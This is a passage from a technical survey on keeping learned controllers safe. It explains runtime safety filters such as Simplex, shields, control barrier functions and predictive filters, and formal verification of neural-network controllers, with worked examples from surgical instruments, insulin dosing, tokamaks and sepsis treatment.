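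The designers also have to specify when the policy gets control back. If this happens as soon as the plant is clear of the boundary, a policy that keeps pushing towards the boundary can make the two controllers alternate rapidly and wear out the actuators. Auto GCAS avoids this by holding the manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. In the traditional Simplex design, once the fallback takes over, it stays in control. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) instead return control to a neural network and retrain it after it has proposed an unsafe action. One of their case studies is an artificial pancreas. Retraining the controller while it treats a patient doesn't affect the safety argument, because that argument never relied on the network.

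Even the fallback doesn't always need its own proof. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks at run time. In designs of this type, the fallback proposes a complete plan for reaching safety, and the system stores the latest plan that passed the check. If a new plan fails, the plant follows the stored one. Mehmood and colleagues used the architecture to prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16s flown by neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands.

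*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that the plant is safe only if the safety controller and the decision module both run correctly. A safety filter that runs on the same computer as the policy could therefore fail in the same crash.

### Shields computed from a finite model

Engineers can compute a *shield* by working backwards from failure through a model with a finite number of states. Suppose a surgical instrument is a whole number of millimetres from a forbidden region and moves towards it at 0, 1, 2 or 3 mm per step. Before each move, the controller can change the speed by at most 1 mm per step, and the instrument then moves at the new speed.

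1. The program marks every state in which all possible actions take the instrument into the region at once. These are 0 mm away at speed 2 or 3, and 1 mm away at speed 3.
2. It then marks every state in which all actions lead into the region or to a marked state. This adds 2 mm away at speed 3, because even slowing to 2 would leave the instrument at the edge with too much speed to stop.
3. It repeats this until a round adds nothing, which here happens in the third round.

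At run time, the shield removes any action that leads into the region or to a marked state. At 4 mm and speed 2, it blocks speeding up, which would put the instrument 1 mm away at speed 3. It allows holding the speed or slowing down.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to compute shields from rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events, such as "never open one valve until the other has closed". In its experiments, policies trained with a shield did at least as well as those trained without one. The main drawback, according to the paper, is that the method needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe.

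The model may also give the wrong probabilities for what happens next. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore allows a range of transition probabilities. It proves that its shield always leaves at least one action available and keeps the chance of breaking the rule below a chosen value, provided that the finite model correctly represents the plant. Marzari and colleagues say researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small, discrete problems. Dividing just eight measurements into 20 levels each gives about 26 billion states.

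### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* avoids the grid by describing the set with a formula. Let the plant move according to $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the action, and let $h(x)$ be a function that is non-negative inside the set and zero on its boundary. By the chain rule,

$$\dot h = \nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big).$$

The plant can't leave the set if $h$ never decreases on the boundary. But a rule that applied only there would have no effect until the last moment. Engineers therefore let $h$ decrease inside the set, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

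$$\dot h \ge -k\,h(x),$$

where $k$ is a positive gain. If this holds at all times, then $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-kt}$, which is never negative for a plant that starts inside the set. The function $h$ qualifies as a control barrier function if every state in the set has at least one available action that satisfies the condition.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives a condition that is linear in $u$. The filter then looks for the permitted action closest to the policy's proposal $\hat u$:

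$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - \hat u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) + k\,h(x) \ge 0.$$

This is a *quadratic program*, a standard type of optimisation problem that a computer can often solve at every control step. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) showed how to add a condition to the same program that drives the plant towards its target. Changing an action as little as possible is much less disruptive than switching to a fallback. In the insulin example, the smallest safe change would be to give 1 unit instead of none, since $130 - 40 \times 1.5 = 70$.

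Now let a surgical instrument be $x$ millimetres from tissue, with a required margin of 2 mm and a gain of 5 per second. The barrier function is $h = x - 2$. If the instrument approaches at speed $v$, then $\dot h = -v$, and the condition becomes

$$v \le 5(x - 2).$$

When the instrument is 4 mm from the tissue, it may approach at up to 10 mm per second. At 2.2 mm, the limit is 1 mm per second. If the policy outputs an approach speed of 8 mm per second, the filter allows it at 4 mm but reduces it to 1 mm per second at 2.2 mm. The filter never restricts movement away from the tissue.

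Suppose the motors can be off by 1 mm per second. An instrument that receives a command to approach at $v$ may then approach at $v + 1$, so the filter has to require $v + 1 \le 5(x-2)$. The permitted speed at 2.2 mm falls to zero:

| Distance from tissue | Permitted approach speed | With a speed error of up to 1 mm/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 10 mm/s | 9 mm/s |
| 3 mm | 5 mm/s | 4 mm/s |
| 2.2 mm | 1 mm/s | 0 |
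| 2 mm | 0 | Must retreat at 1 mm/s |

To protect the 2 mm margin, the filter now keeps the instrument out of a further 0.2 mm, where the surgeon might need to work. If the filter ignored the error, the instrument could drift to 1.8 mm, where the original rule would make it retreat at 1 mm per second, just enough to cancel the error. In this case, the small error therefore causes a violation of only 0.2 mm. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studies this kind of robustness in general, for systems whose real motion differs from the equations.

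The calculation also assumes that the instrument can change speed instantly. If it can brake at only 20 mm per second squared, it needs $10^2/(2 \times 20) = 2.5$ mm to stop from 10 mm per second. If it starts braking 4 mm from the tissue, it would stop 1.5 mm away, even though the filter had allowed its speed. A higher gain makes this worse by allowing the same speed closer to the tissue.

The remedy is to include the speed in the state and use the braking limit in the barrier function. With $h = 2a(x-2) - v^2$ and $a = 20$, the highest speed from which the instrument can still stop in time at 4 mm is about 8.9 mm per second. More complicated plants may have several safety limits that conflict with one another or with the limits of the actuators. The quadratic program then has no solution, and the filter can't produce a safe action. For plants with linear equations, *Feasibility and Explicit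 Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for finding regions where this can't happen and illustrates the tests on an aircraft model.

### Filters that require a safe plan

A *predictive safety filter* accepts an action only if it can find a complete safe plan that starts with that action. In the version by Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, the filter solves this problem at every step:

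$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|\hat u - u_0\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i),\; x_i \in S,\; u_i \in U,\; x_N \in C_b.$$

The filter plans $N$ actions, keeping the first as close as possible to the policy's proposal. Every predicted state must be in the safe set $S$, and the last must be in a smaller set $C_b$, where a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. The filter applies only the first action and then plans again.

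$C_b$ could be the set of states in which the instrument is at rest at least 2 mm from the tissue. Suppose the filter acts every 0.1 seconds and the instrument brakes at 20 mm per second squared, so its speed falls by 2 mm per second at each step. When the instrument is 4 mm from the tissue, it has 2 mm in which to stop. If the policy's command is 10 mm per second, moving at that speed for one step and then braking would cover $0.1 \times (10 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2) = 3$ mm, which is too far. Starting at 8 mm per second would cover exactly 2 mm, so the filter reduces the command to 8 mm per second.

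When the filter finds no new plan, it continues with the plan stored from the earlier step, and then switches to the controller for $C_b$. For an uncertain plant, Wabersich and Zeilinger surround the predicted path with a tube that widens over time, and tighten the limits on the path so that the whole tube stays within the original limits. The guarantee then holds with a chosen probability for the entire run.

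A safety filter that solves an optimisation problem at every step can take a long and unpredictable time to compute. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, turn a precomputed invariant set directly into a barrier function, with one parameter that controls how early the filter intervenes. They also offer a learned approximation for systems with little time to compute, but the formal guarantee applies only to the exact version.

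### Computing the largest defensible set

All these filters need a set in which the plant can remain safe, and a larger set gives the policy more freedom. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* finds the largest one by treating control as a game against the worst possible disturbance. Let $\varphi(x)$ be non-negative in harmless states, and let $V(x)$ be the lowest value that $\varphi$ will ever reach if the controller plays as well as possible and the disturbance as badly as possible. In discrete time,

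$$V(x) = \min\left\{\varphi(x),\; \max_{u \in U}\,\min_{w \in W} V(x')\right\},$$

where $x'$ is the next state. A computer starts with $V = \varphi$ and applies this formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. The states with $V(x) \ge 0$ are the ones from which the controller can avoid failure for ever. The calculation also gives the best action in each state, so it supplies a fallback controller along with the set.

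*A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) lists anaesthesia among the applications and reports that the method handles general plant equations and sets of almost any shape. The method's weakness is the size of the grid on which the computer stores $V$. With 100 points for each state variable, two variables need 10,000 values, three need a million, and six need a trillion, or about 8 terabytes at 8 bytes per value. A robot arm with six joints has 12 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so its grid would have $10^{24}$ points. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) gives this exponential growth as the reason direct application is usually intractable, and *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five variables.

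The second of these builds on DeepReach, which replaces the grid with a neural network that approximates $V$. This scales much further, but the network may assign a positive value to a state from which failure is unavoidable, so its output needs separate assurance. A learned barrier function has the same problem, and proving it correct still requires verifying a neural network.

### A predictive filter learned by reinforcement learning

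In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) keep the quadratic program of a predictive filter but learn its constraints by trial and error instead of deriving them from a model. The reward penalises violations and large changes to the proposed action, and adds a bonus when the filter leaves an action almost unchanged. At run time, the filter performs a fixed number of solver steps, typically about ten, so its computing time is predictable.

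They tested the filter in simulation on three standard problems. The hardest was balancing a pole on a moving cart while random errors of increasing size disturbed the commands. The table shows the share of time steps with a violation over 100 runs for each setting.

| Task and average command error | No filter | Conventional predictive filter | Ordinary neural network as filter | Learned quadratic program |
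|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding still, 5 | 78.7% | 0% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Holding still, 8 | 85.3% | No solution | 9.6% | 0% |
| Following a moving target, 5 | 23.3% | 68.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Following a moving target, 8 | 97.3% | No solution | 0.7% | 0% |

The learned filter had no violations in any test, and for the pole it needed about one thirty-sixth of the conventional filter's computation. With no violations in 100 runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

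The comparison probably understates how well a conventional filter can perform. The filter used a linear approximation of the pole's motion, while the simulator used the full nonlinear equations. That may be why it did worse than no filter in one test, though Yin and colleagues blame its short planning horizon. They also count the filter as having failed when the solver found no solution, whereas Wabersich and Zeilinger's design would have continued with a stored plan. On a simpler water-tank problem, the conventional filter had no violations either.

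Yin and colleagues also offer a certificate. For a safe set $\{x : Gx \le c\}$, it requires that

$$G\big(Ax + B\,\pi_\theta(x, \hat u)\big) \le c$$

for every state $x$ in the set and every proposed action $\hat u$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the learned filter. This is invariance again, so a filter that passes would keep the plant in the set whatever the policy proposed. Checking every case exactly is hard, so they suggest computing a bound that is sometimes too pessimistic but never wrongly approves a filter.

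The certificate has several limits. Its proof requires a linear model of the plant, given by the matrices $A$ and $B$, even though the filter is trained without a model. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the balanced pole, which is nonlinear. The proof also assumes that the solver runs until it finds the exact answer, but the deployed filter stops after about ten steps. It doesn't account for disturbances or model errors, which Yin and colleagues leave for future work.

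### Wrong models, sensor faults and delay

A filter with a wrong model can let a dangerous action through. Suppose the insulin filter is based on a glucose drop of 40 mg/dL per unit, but the actual drop that day is 60. The 1-unit dose allowed at 130 mg/dL would then bring the patient to $130 - 60 \times 1.5 = 40$ mg/dL. If the manufacturer knows that the drop never exceeds 60 per unit, the filter can use that figure and allow half a unit, but the patient will then often receive less insulin than would have been safe.

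The plant may also reach a state that the filter's equations rule out. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) note in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the model can cause a predictive filter to fail this way. They add a second optimisation problem that allows constraint violations but penalises them. It always has a solution, and it guides the plant back to states where the original filter works. But an insulin-only pump has no action that would help a patient whose blood glucose is already at 40 mg/dL.

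Sensor faults are harder to handle because the filter usually receives the same wrong measurement as the policy. A larger margin can cover a known maximum error, but not a failed sensor. Auto GCAS checks that its components are still sending signals and that the values are plausible, partly because a navigation fault could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. If a supporting subsystem fails, Auto GCAS doesn't activate.

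Having a safety filter switch itself off when a sensor fails makes sense in an aircraft with an alert pilot. A learned policy is a poor substitute for the pilot, because it may be relying on the same failed sensor. A filter for a learned controller therefore has to hand over to a suitable fallback or a person instead of switching itself off.

Delay makes a correct measurement out of date. At 10 mm per second, an instrument moves 0.5 mm in 50 milliseconds, so a filter still using a reading of 4 mm would permit 10 mm per second at a real distance of 3.5 mm, where the limit should be 7.5 mm per second. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to handle the time between decisions, which is to shrink the permitted set by the furthest the plant could move in that time. The same method works for delays. With a top speed of 20 mm per second and a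 delay of 50 milliseconds, the filter would add 1 mm to the margin.

### Filters that block useful actions

Each of these margins leaves the policy less room, and people may switch off a filter that interferes too often. The requirements for Auto GCAS therefore put preventing collisions last, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The designers used a 1995 study of when pilots flying towards the ground thought an aggressive recovery should begin. They then counted an automatic recovery as acceptable only if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. During development, one pilot said a single false activation would probably make pilots turn the system off.

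A filter can also block progress. Suppose an artery lies directly between an instrument and its target, and the policy keeps commanding a straight line. A barrier filter may cancel the movement towards the artery, leaving no other movement, so the instrument stops at the safety margin and stays there. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted resting points, along with cases in which the controlled system circles endlessly or drifts away without limit. All of these behaviours can satisfy the filter's condition, but none would be acceptable if the patient were bleeding.

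One solution is to train the policy with the safety filter in place, so that it learns to avoid actions the filter would correct. *FAITH* (2026), which learns a filter for systems with many state variables, found that performance fell when the policy trained without experiencing the filter's corrections. Safety also fell slightly, possibly because the policy proposed more unsafe actions, which made it harder to learn a good filter.

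### Policies that rely on the filter

Training with a filter carries the risk that the policy never learns which commands are dangerous. At 2.2 mm from the tissue, the barrier filter reduces commands of both 8 and 20 mm per second to 1 mm per second. The two commands then have the same result and earn the same reward, so the policy doesn't learn that one is worse than the other.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) measured how often policies trained with a safety filter collide once it is removed. In simulation, three agents had to avoid one another and four obstacles. Without the filter, a policy trained with a common algorithm, soft actor-critic, collided in 98.3% of runs, and one trained with implicit Q-learning collided in 8.0%. The researchers then trained policies to reproduce the filter's corrections as well as to earn reward. These policies had no collisions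 in the same setting without the filter. With 16 agents, which training had not included, they collided in 2–13% of runs, so this method is not a good reason to remove a filter from a safety-critical plant.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested on a larger scale whether policies trained with a safety filter come to depend on it. They trained 880 policies, with one of four types of filter or none, and tested each policy with the filter on and off. They conclude that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence. They are also sceptical of the wider literature on safe reinforcement learning. When they corrected unfair comparisons in earlier work, such as easier starting conditions for the safe method, almost all of that method's claimed advantages disappeared.

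A policy's dependence on the filter can be useful if the filter always stays on. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), each policy chooses both an action and how long to wait before the next one. With a filter to catch mistakes, the policies learned to wait longer and needed fewer control steps, by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84. Rewarding stability without the filter didn't achieve the same result.

But any fallback gives less protection the more often it is needed. Hobbs and colleagues mention that test pilots trusted Auto GCAS more once they knew it was 98% reliable. If this means that 2% of necessary recoveries fail, the system is a valuable backup for a pilot who may need it once in a career, but a policy that needed it every week would crash about once a year.

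Engineers can detect this dependence before deployment by running the policy in simulation with the filter off, as Hamilton and colleagues did, and by counting how often the filter intervenes when it is on. In one test in *Learning When to Act* with a fixed waiting time, the filter overrode the policy on 80.6% of steps. At that rate, the fallback chooses most of the actions, so engineers should judge the system by how well the fallback treats the patient or runs the plant.

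## Can a trained controller be proved safe before use?

*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof, usually by computer, that a model of a system has a stated property in every case within a stated range. Current tools can prove that a trained network keeps its output within a limit over a range of measurements. For small plants with known equations, they can also prove that the plant stays in its safe set. They are still far from being able to prove this for plasmas or patients.

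A safety filter removes the need to prove the policy itself safe. But some plants have no fallback good enough for a filter to use, and a learned filter needs its own proof.

### One decision and the whole loop

Suppose that $x$ is the current in a tokamak coil, as a fraction of its limit, and that a tiny network changes the current at each step by

$$y = \text{ReLU}(2x - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x).$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. In one step, the network changes the current from $x$ to $x + y$, where $x$ and $y$ are fractions of the limit. An engineer wants to prove that the network never raises the current by more than a quarter of the limit in one step, which means that $y \le 0.25$ for every $x$ from 0 to 1.

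This property concerns one decision. Marzari and colleagues describe tools for checking such properties as the most mature in the field, partly because they need no model of the plant. But a network that satisfies the property can still be unsafe over time. If the engineer knows only that $y \le 0.25$, a current of 0.9 could rise to 1.15 in one step, and a current of 0.5 could pass the limit in three. A tighter bound on each step would only delay this. To rule it out, the engineer has to consider how each action changes the current and what the network does next.

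### Searching every case

For a network this small, an engineer can check the one-decision property by hand. Between 0 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is $x$. When $x$ is at most 0.5, the other ReLU is zero, so $y = -x$, which is never positive. When $x$ is above 0.5, $y = (2x - 1) - x = x - 1$, which exceeds 0.25 only if $x$ exceeds 1.25. That is outside the range, so the property holds.

Exact solvers automate this search. They write the network and the opposite of the property as a set of constraints, then look for an input that satisfies them all. Any such input is a counterexample that the engineer can run, and showing that none exists proves the property.

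Each ReLU that could be on or off doubles the number of combinations, so 100 of them give about $10^{30}$. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but the problem is *NP-hard*. No known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

### Bounding every output

*Bound propagation* is usually faster. It calculates a range for each value in the network from the ranges of its inputs, layer by layer. In the example, $2x - 1$ lies between −1 and 1, so $\text{ReLU}(2x-1)$ lies between 0 and 1, as does $\text{ReLU}(x)$. Their difference therefore lies between −1 and 1.

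These bounds are correct but loose, since $y$ stays between −0.5 and 0. The upper bound combines the value of one ReLU at $x = 1$ with the value of the other at $x = 0$, although $x$ can't be both at once. The result is an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones.

Let $R(X)$ be the over-approximated set of outputs for inputs in $X$, and let $U$ be the set of unsafe outputs. The verifier has proved safety if the two sets don't meet:

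$$R(X) \cap U = \emptyset.$$

Here $U$ contains every value above 0.25. The range from −1 to 1 overlaps $U$, so the calculation doesn't prove that the network is safe. It doesn't prove that the network is unsafe either, because the overlap may contain only values the network can't output. Marzari and colleagues define a violation in this setting as $R(X)$ lying entirely inside $U$. Meeting that condition would establish a violation, but a network can also violate a property at a single input, so a network that doesn't meet it may still be unsafe.

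When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the input range and try again on each piece, a method called *branch and bound*:

| Range of $x$ | $\text{ReLU}(2x-1)$ | $\text{ReLU}(x)$ | Bounds on $y$ | Is $y \le 0.25$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | Not proved |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | Proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −1 to 0.5 | Not proved |
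| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | −0.75 to 0 | Proved |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.25 | Proved |

The three pieces marked "Proved" cover the whole range, so the property holds everywhere. Splitting takes much more computation when there are more inputs, because halving the range of each of 20 measurements gives about a million pieces.

Better bounds reduce the need to split. The verifier can use a straight line as a bound instead of a fixed number. Between 0 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(2x-1)$ never rises above the line joining its two end values, which is $x$. So $y \le x - x = 0$, which proves the property without splitting. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won this year's main competition in the field, combines such linear bounds with branch and bound.

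### How large a network can be checked

The table gives a selection of the networks that the tools had to check, taken from the competition report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

| Problem | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stability certificates for learned controllers | 275 | 6 |
| Other certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
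| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Power-system optimisation | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 |
| Image classification with VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the problems that were set, and a tool may run out of time on any of them. The tokamak network of Degrave and colleagues, with 266,280 parameters, is well within this range, so its size alone doesn't rule out proofs about single decisions. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, because a typical property for an image classifier covers tiny changes to one picture, whereas a safety property for a controller may have to cover its whole operating range.

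Finding every input that leads to an unsafe action is harder than finding one. Marzari and colleagues report a comparison on an aircraft collision-avoidance network, in which an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe region. A method that doesn't have to map the whole region found 90.8% of it in 12.8 seconds, and a probabilistic method covered 90.5% in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Engineers can use an incomplete map to see where to retrain a policy, but not to prove that the remaining inputs are safe.

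A proof also depends on the software that produced it. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds its numbers. A bound that only just meets its limit, as in the last row of the splitting example, leaves no room for rounding error. Ladner and colleagues write that counterexamples extremely close to a limit can still change from valid to invalid depending on the details of the arithmetic.

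The competition penalises verifier errors heavily. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool that is wrong once in 16 answers scores zero. The second-placed tool, vibecheck, came from two months of work with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. Checking the same property with at least two independently written verifiers would be sensible for a safety-critical plant.

### Following the plant over time

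To verify the closed loop, a program starts with a set of possible plant states and bounds the actions the policy could take in them. It then bounds the states the plant could reach before the next decision, called the *reachable set*, and repeats both steps from there. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes this alternation between controller and plant. If no reachable set overlaps the set of unsafe states, the plant is safe over the period the calculation covers.

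The proof can also cover all future time. If the reachable set at one step lies inside the set from the previous step, the plant can never leave that earlier set, so the program can stop.

Over-approximation makes this difficult because each step starts from the previous step's error. In the coil example, suppose the program knows the exact range of $y$, −0.5 to 0, but treats $x$ and $y$ as unrelated. Adding the two ranges gives a current between −0.5 and 1 after one step, −1 and 1 after two, and −1.5 and 1 after three. The coil has the same limit in both directions, so the third result looks like a possible violation. But for any $x$ between 0 and 1, the new current is exactly

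$$x + y = \text{ReLU}(2x - 1),$$

which also lies between 0 and 1. A program that keeps track of how $y$ depends on $x$ finds this after one step. Since the new range lies inside the old one, it has proved that the coil stays within its limit for ever.

In larger problems, a program can track such relationships only approximately. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four tools tried to verify 12 simulated plants with neural-network controllers. One tool, CORA from the Technical University of Munich, proved 14 of 23 properties, found real violations of 7 and left 2 undecided. The table shows some of CORA's results.

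| Plant | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Proved in 3 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Proved in 33 s |
| Aeroplane | 12 | 2 s | Violation found |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | Proved for a smaller starting set |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | Proved in 412 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | Proved in 2 s |
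| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Undecided |

Simulations of the spacecraft looked stable, but Sasaki and colleagues report that the over-approximated set of reachable states "explodes over time". For the pole on a cart, the starting range of each variable had to be reduced to 40% for CORA, which leaves $0.4^4 \approx 2.6\%$ of the original set's volume. The quadrotor proof allowed for different starting positions and speeds, but assumed that the aircraft started exactly level and was not rotating.

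Training strongly affected verification time in the two navigation results. Both networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but CORA verified the robust one, which was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, about 180 times faster. Engineers who want a proof should therefore plan for it before training the policy.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) applies branch and bound to the whole control loop and tests the method on nine plants from the 2025 competition. It replaces each plant's continuous motion with fixed time steps, as the competition organisers recommended. The proof covers only the stepped equations, so it could miss a violation that occurs between steps or that the approximation hides.

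### Replacing trajectories with a certificate

Instead of following the plant step by step, engineers can look for a function that proves invariance directly. A control barrier function, which filters use at run time, can do this before deployment. Researchers train a second network $B(x)$ alongside the policy, and a verifier checks three conditions:

- $B(x) \ge 0$ for every starting state.
- $B(x) < 0$ for every unsafe state.
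- If $B(x) \ge 0$, then $B(x') \ge 0$, where $x'$ is the state after the policy's next action.

A plant that starts with $B \ge 0$ then stays there, so it can never reach an unsafe state. For the coil, $B(x) = 1 - |x|$ works because a current between 0 and 1 stays in that range and the network leaves a negative current unchanged.

The third condition covers only one step, so a verifier can treat the policy, the plant's equations and $B$ as one large network and check the condition like any other one-decision property. Unlike the limit on $y$, this condition includes the plant, so a proof that uses it can cover all future time. A verifier can check a learned Lyapunov function in the same way.

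If the check fails, researchers can add the counterexample to the training data and try again. A failed certificate doesn't mean the policy is unsafe, since another function might pass. The certificate networks in the competition were very small, with at most about 4,000 parameters. One likely reason is that the third condition must hold throughout a region of the state space. The plant's equations can also make the combined calculation much harder to bound than the policy alone.

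### Repairing a controller that fails

Retraining a policy that fails verification may cause new failures elsewhere. ReachECO, which Kresse and colleagues presented in November 2026, instead changes the policy's actions only where they prevent a proof.

One way to prove a trained controller safe requires a policy that divides the state space into box-shaped cells and takes a single fixed action in each. The verifier then doesn't have to bound a network's output, because every state in a cell leads to the same action. Kresse and colleagues used networks made of small logic tables, which can be trained with the usual gradient methods and have an exact equivalent as a digital circuit.

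The procedure has four steps:

1. ReachECO computes reachable sets until one meets the unsafe set or a state from which it has found that failure is unavoidable.
2. It looks for another action that would keep the plant safe at the next step. If there is none, it goes back one decision and looks for an action that allows two safe steps, and so on.
3. A solver looks for a choice of actions that satisfies all the repairs together, since two repairs may need different actions in the same cell.
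4. ReachECO changes those cells and resumes verification from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always finishes and that any policy it returns is safe in the model for the stated period. However, it can finish without returning a policy.

ReachECO was tested on three simulated tasks. In adaptive cruise control, it repaired all five policies and proved that they would never hit the car ahead, provided that the car ahead kept a constant speed. The proof covered about 96% of the starting states from which a collision could still be avoided. The average reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861. When ReachECO was given a list of the states from which a collision was unavoidable, the repair took about 2 seconds and changed 8% of the cells. Retraining a policy of the same type until it passed took 25 seconds and changed 97%.

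The second task was a version of spacecraft docking with a larger starting region than the competition's. ReachECO verified three policies all the way to docking, which took more than 850 steps. One policy needed no changes. Another had been safe in only 76% of simulated runs from the starting region, and ReachECO repaired it by changing 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. There must therefore be more than 330 million cells for a plant with only four state variables, although the verifier only has to examine those the plant could reach.

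In the third task, a car had to steer around obstacles. The original policy had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, but verification found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO obtained a proof in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some in regions that the simulated runs almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the original policy had rare failures there or the bounds were too loose. The repair is worthwhile in either case if the changes barely reduce performance.

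All three plants have few variables, and each needed its own bounds on how its state can change between decisions. An engineer with an ordinary network would also have to train a new policy of the kind ReachECO requires.

### Verifying a sepsis policy

A different kind of verification can handle chance. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied it to a benchmark model of sepsis treatment. The model was built from about 17,000 MIMIC-III records in much the same way as the AI Clinician's model, by estimating how 25 treatments move patients between clusters. Its 717 states are 716 clusters and a starting state that represents the mix of patients on admission.

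COOL-MC follows the policy through every state it can reach and calculates the exact probability of an outcome in the model. If $p(s)$ is the probability of survival from state $s$, then

$$p(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, p(s'),$$

with $p = 1$ for survival and $p = 0$ for death. In a small example from Gross, a first treatment leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to another state with probability 0.7. Treatment there leads to survival with probability 0.8. The overall probability is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.86$.

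In the full model, the survival probability under any policy lies between 0.633 and 0.8751, and the learned policy reached the maximum. However, Gross first trained the policy to imitate an optimal policy that the software had already computed. During the later reinforcement learning, a shield replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The result therefore confirms that the network reproduced an optimal policy, without showing that reinforcement learning discovered one.

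The check also measured outcomes that an average reward doesn't show. About 22% of the model's patients survived without ever receiving fluids or vasopressors, and about 10% reached the highest dose of both at some point. In 93.4% of states, the input with the most influence on the policy's choice was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Gross suspects that the policy may be continuing or adjusting the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Such a policy could fail where past doses are a less reliable sign of how ill a patient is. The policy's perfect score did not reveal this weakness, so finding it is probably the most useful result.

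None of these probabilities applies directly to patients. Different people in the same cluster are treated as identical, and the records come from 2001–2012, when treatment practices were different. Confounding can also bias the estimated effects of treatments, and calculating the probabilities exactly can't correct this bias.

These exact probabilities still carry statistical uncertainty because the model's transitions are estimated, although Gross contrasts them with the uncertainty of off-policy evaluation. The model has 17,900 combinations of cluster and treatment. If its records average about 13 steps, as in the similar data that Gottesman and colleagues used, each combination has only about 12 observations on average, and rare treatments have far fewer. Gross repeats the warning of the model's makers that it should not guide medical practice.

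### How far this is from a tokamak or a patient

The largest plants in the closed-loop competition have 12 state variables. A model of TCV would need 19 for the currents in its control coils, plus more for the currents in the vessel and the state of the plasma. The time scale is also a problem, because the quadrotor proof covered 50 decisions and the policy of Degrave and colleagues makes that many in 5 milliseconds. A proof for all future time would avoid this limit, but only if its bounds on the reachable set stayed tight until the set stopped growing.

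A verifier would also need guaranteed bounds on how every plasma in a set responds to the coils, but a simulator normally calculates the response of one plasma at a time. Even a successful proof would not account for effects missing from the simulator, such as the spread of heat and current, which Degrave and colleagues left out of theirs.

For insulin dosing, the computation may be less difficult than choosing which meals, illnesses and responses to insulin the proof must cover. A simple glucose model can have about as many variables as the competition's plants, but if the proof must cover every possibility, there may be no acceptable dose.

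Policies with memory are harder to verify because a verifier has to consider every history of measurements that could occur. A dosing policy, for example, may respond to hours of earlier measurements. Marzari and colleagues say that existing methods tend to include impossible histories, which makes their bounds too loose. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scalability and building correct, useful models of the environment among the current challenges.

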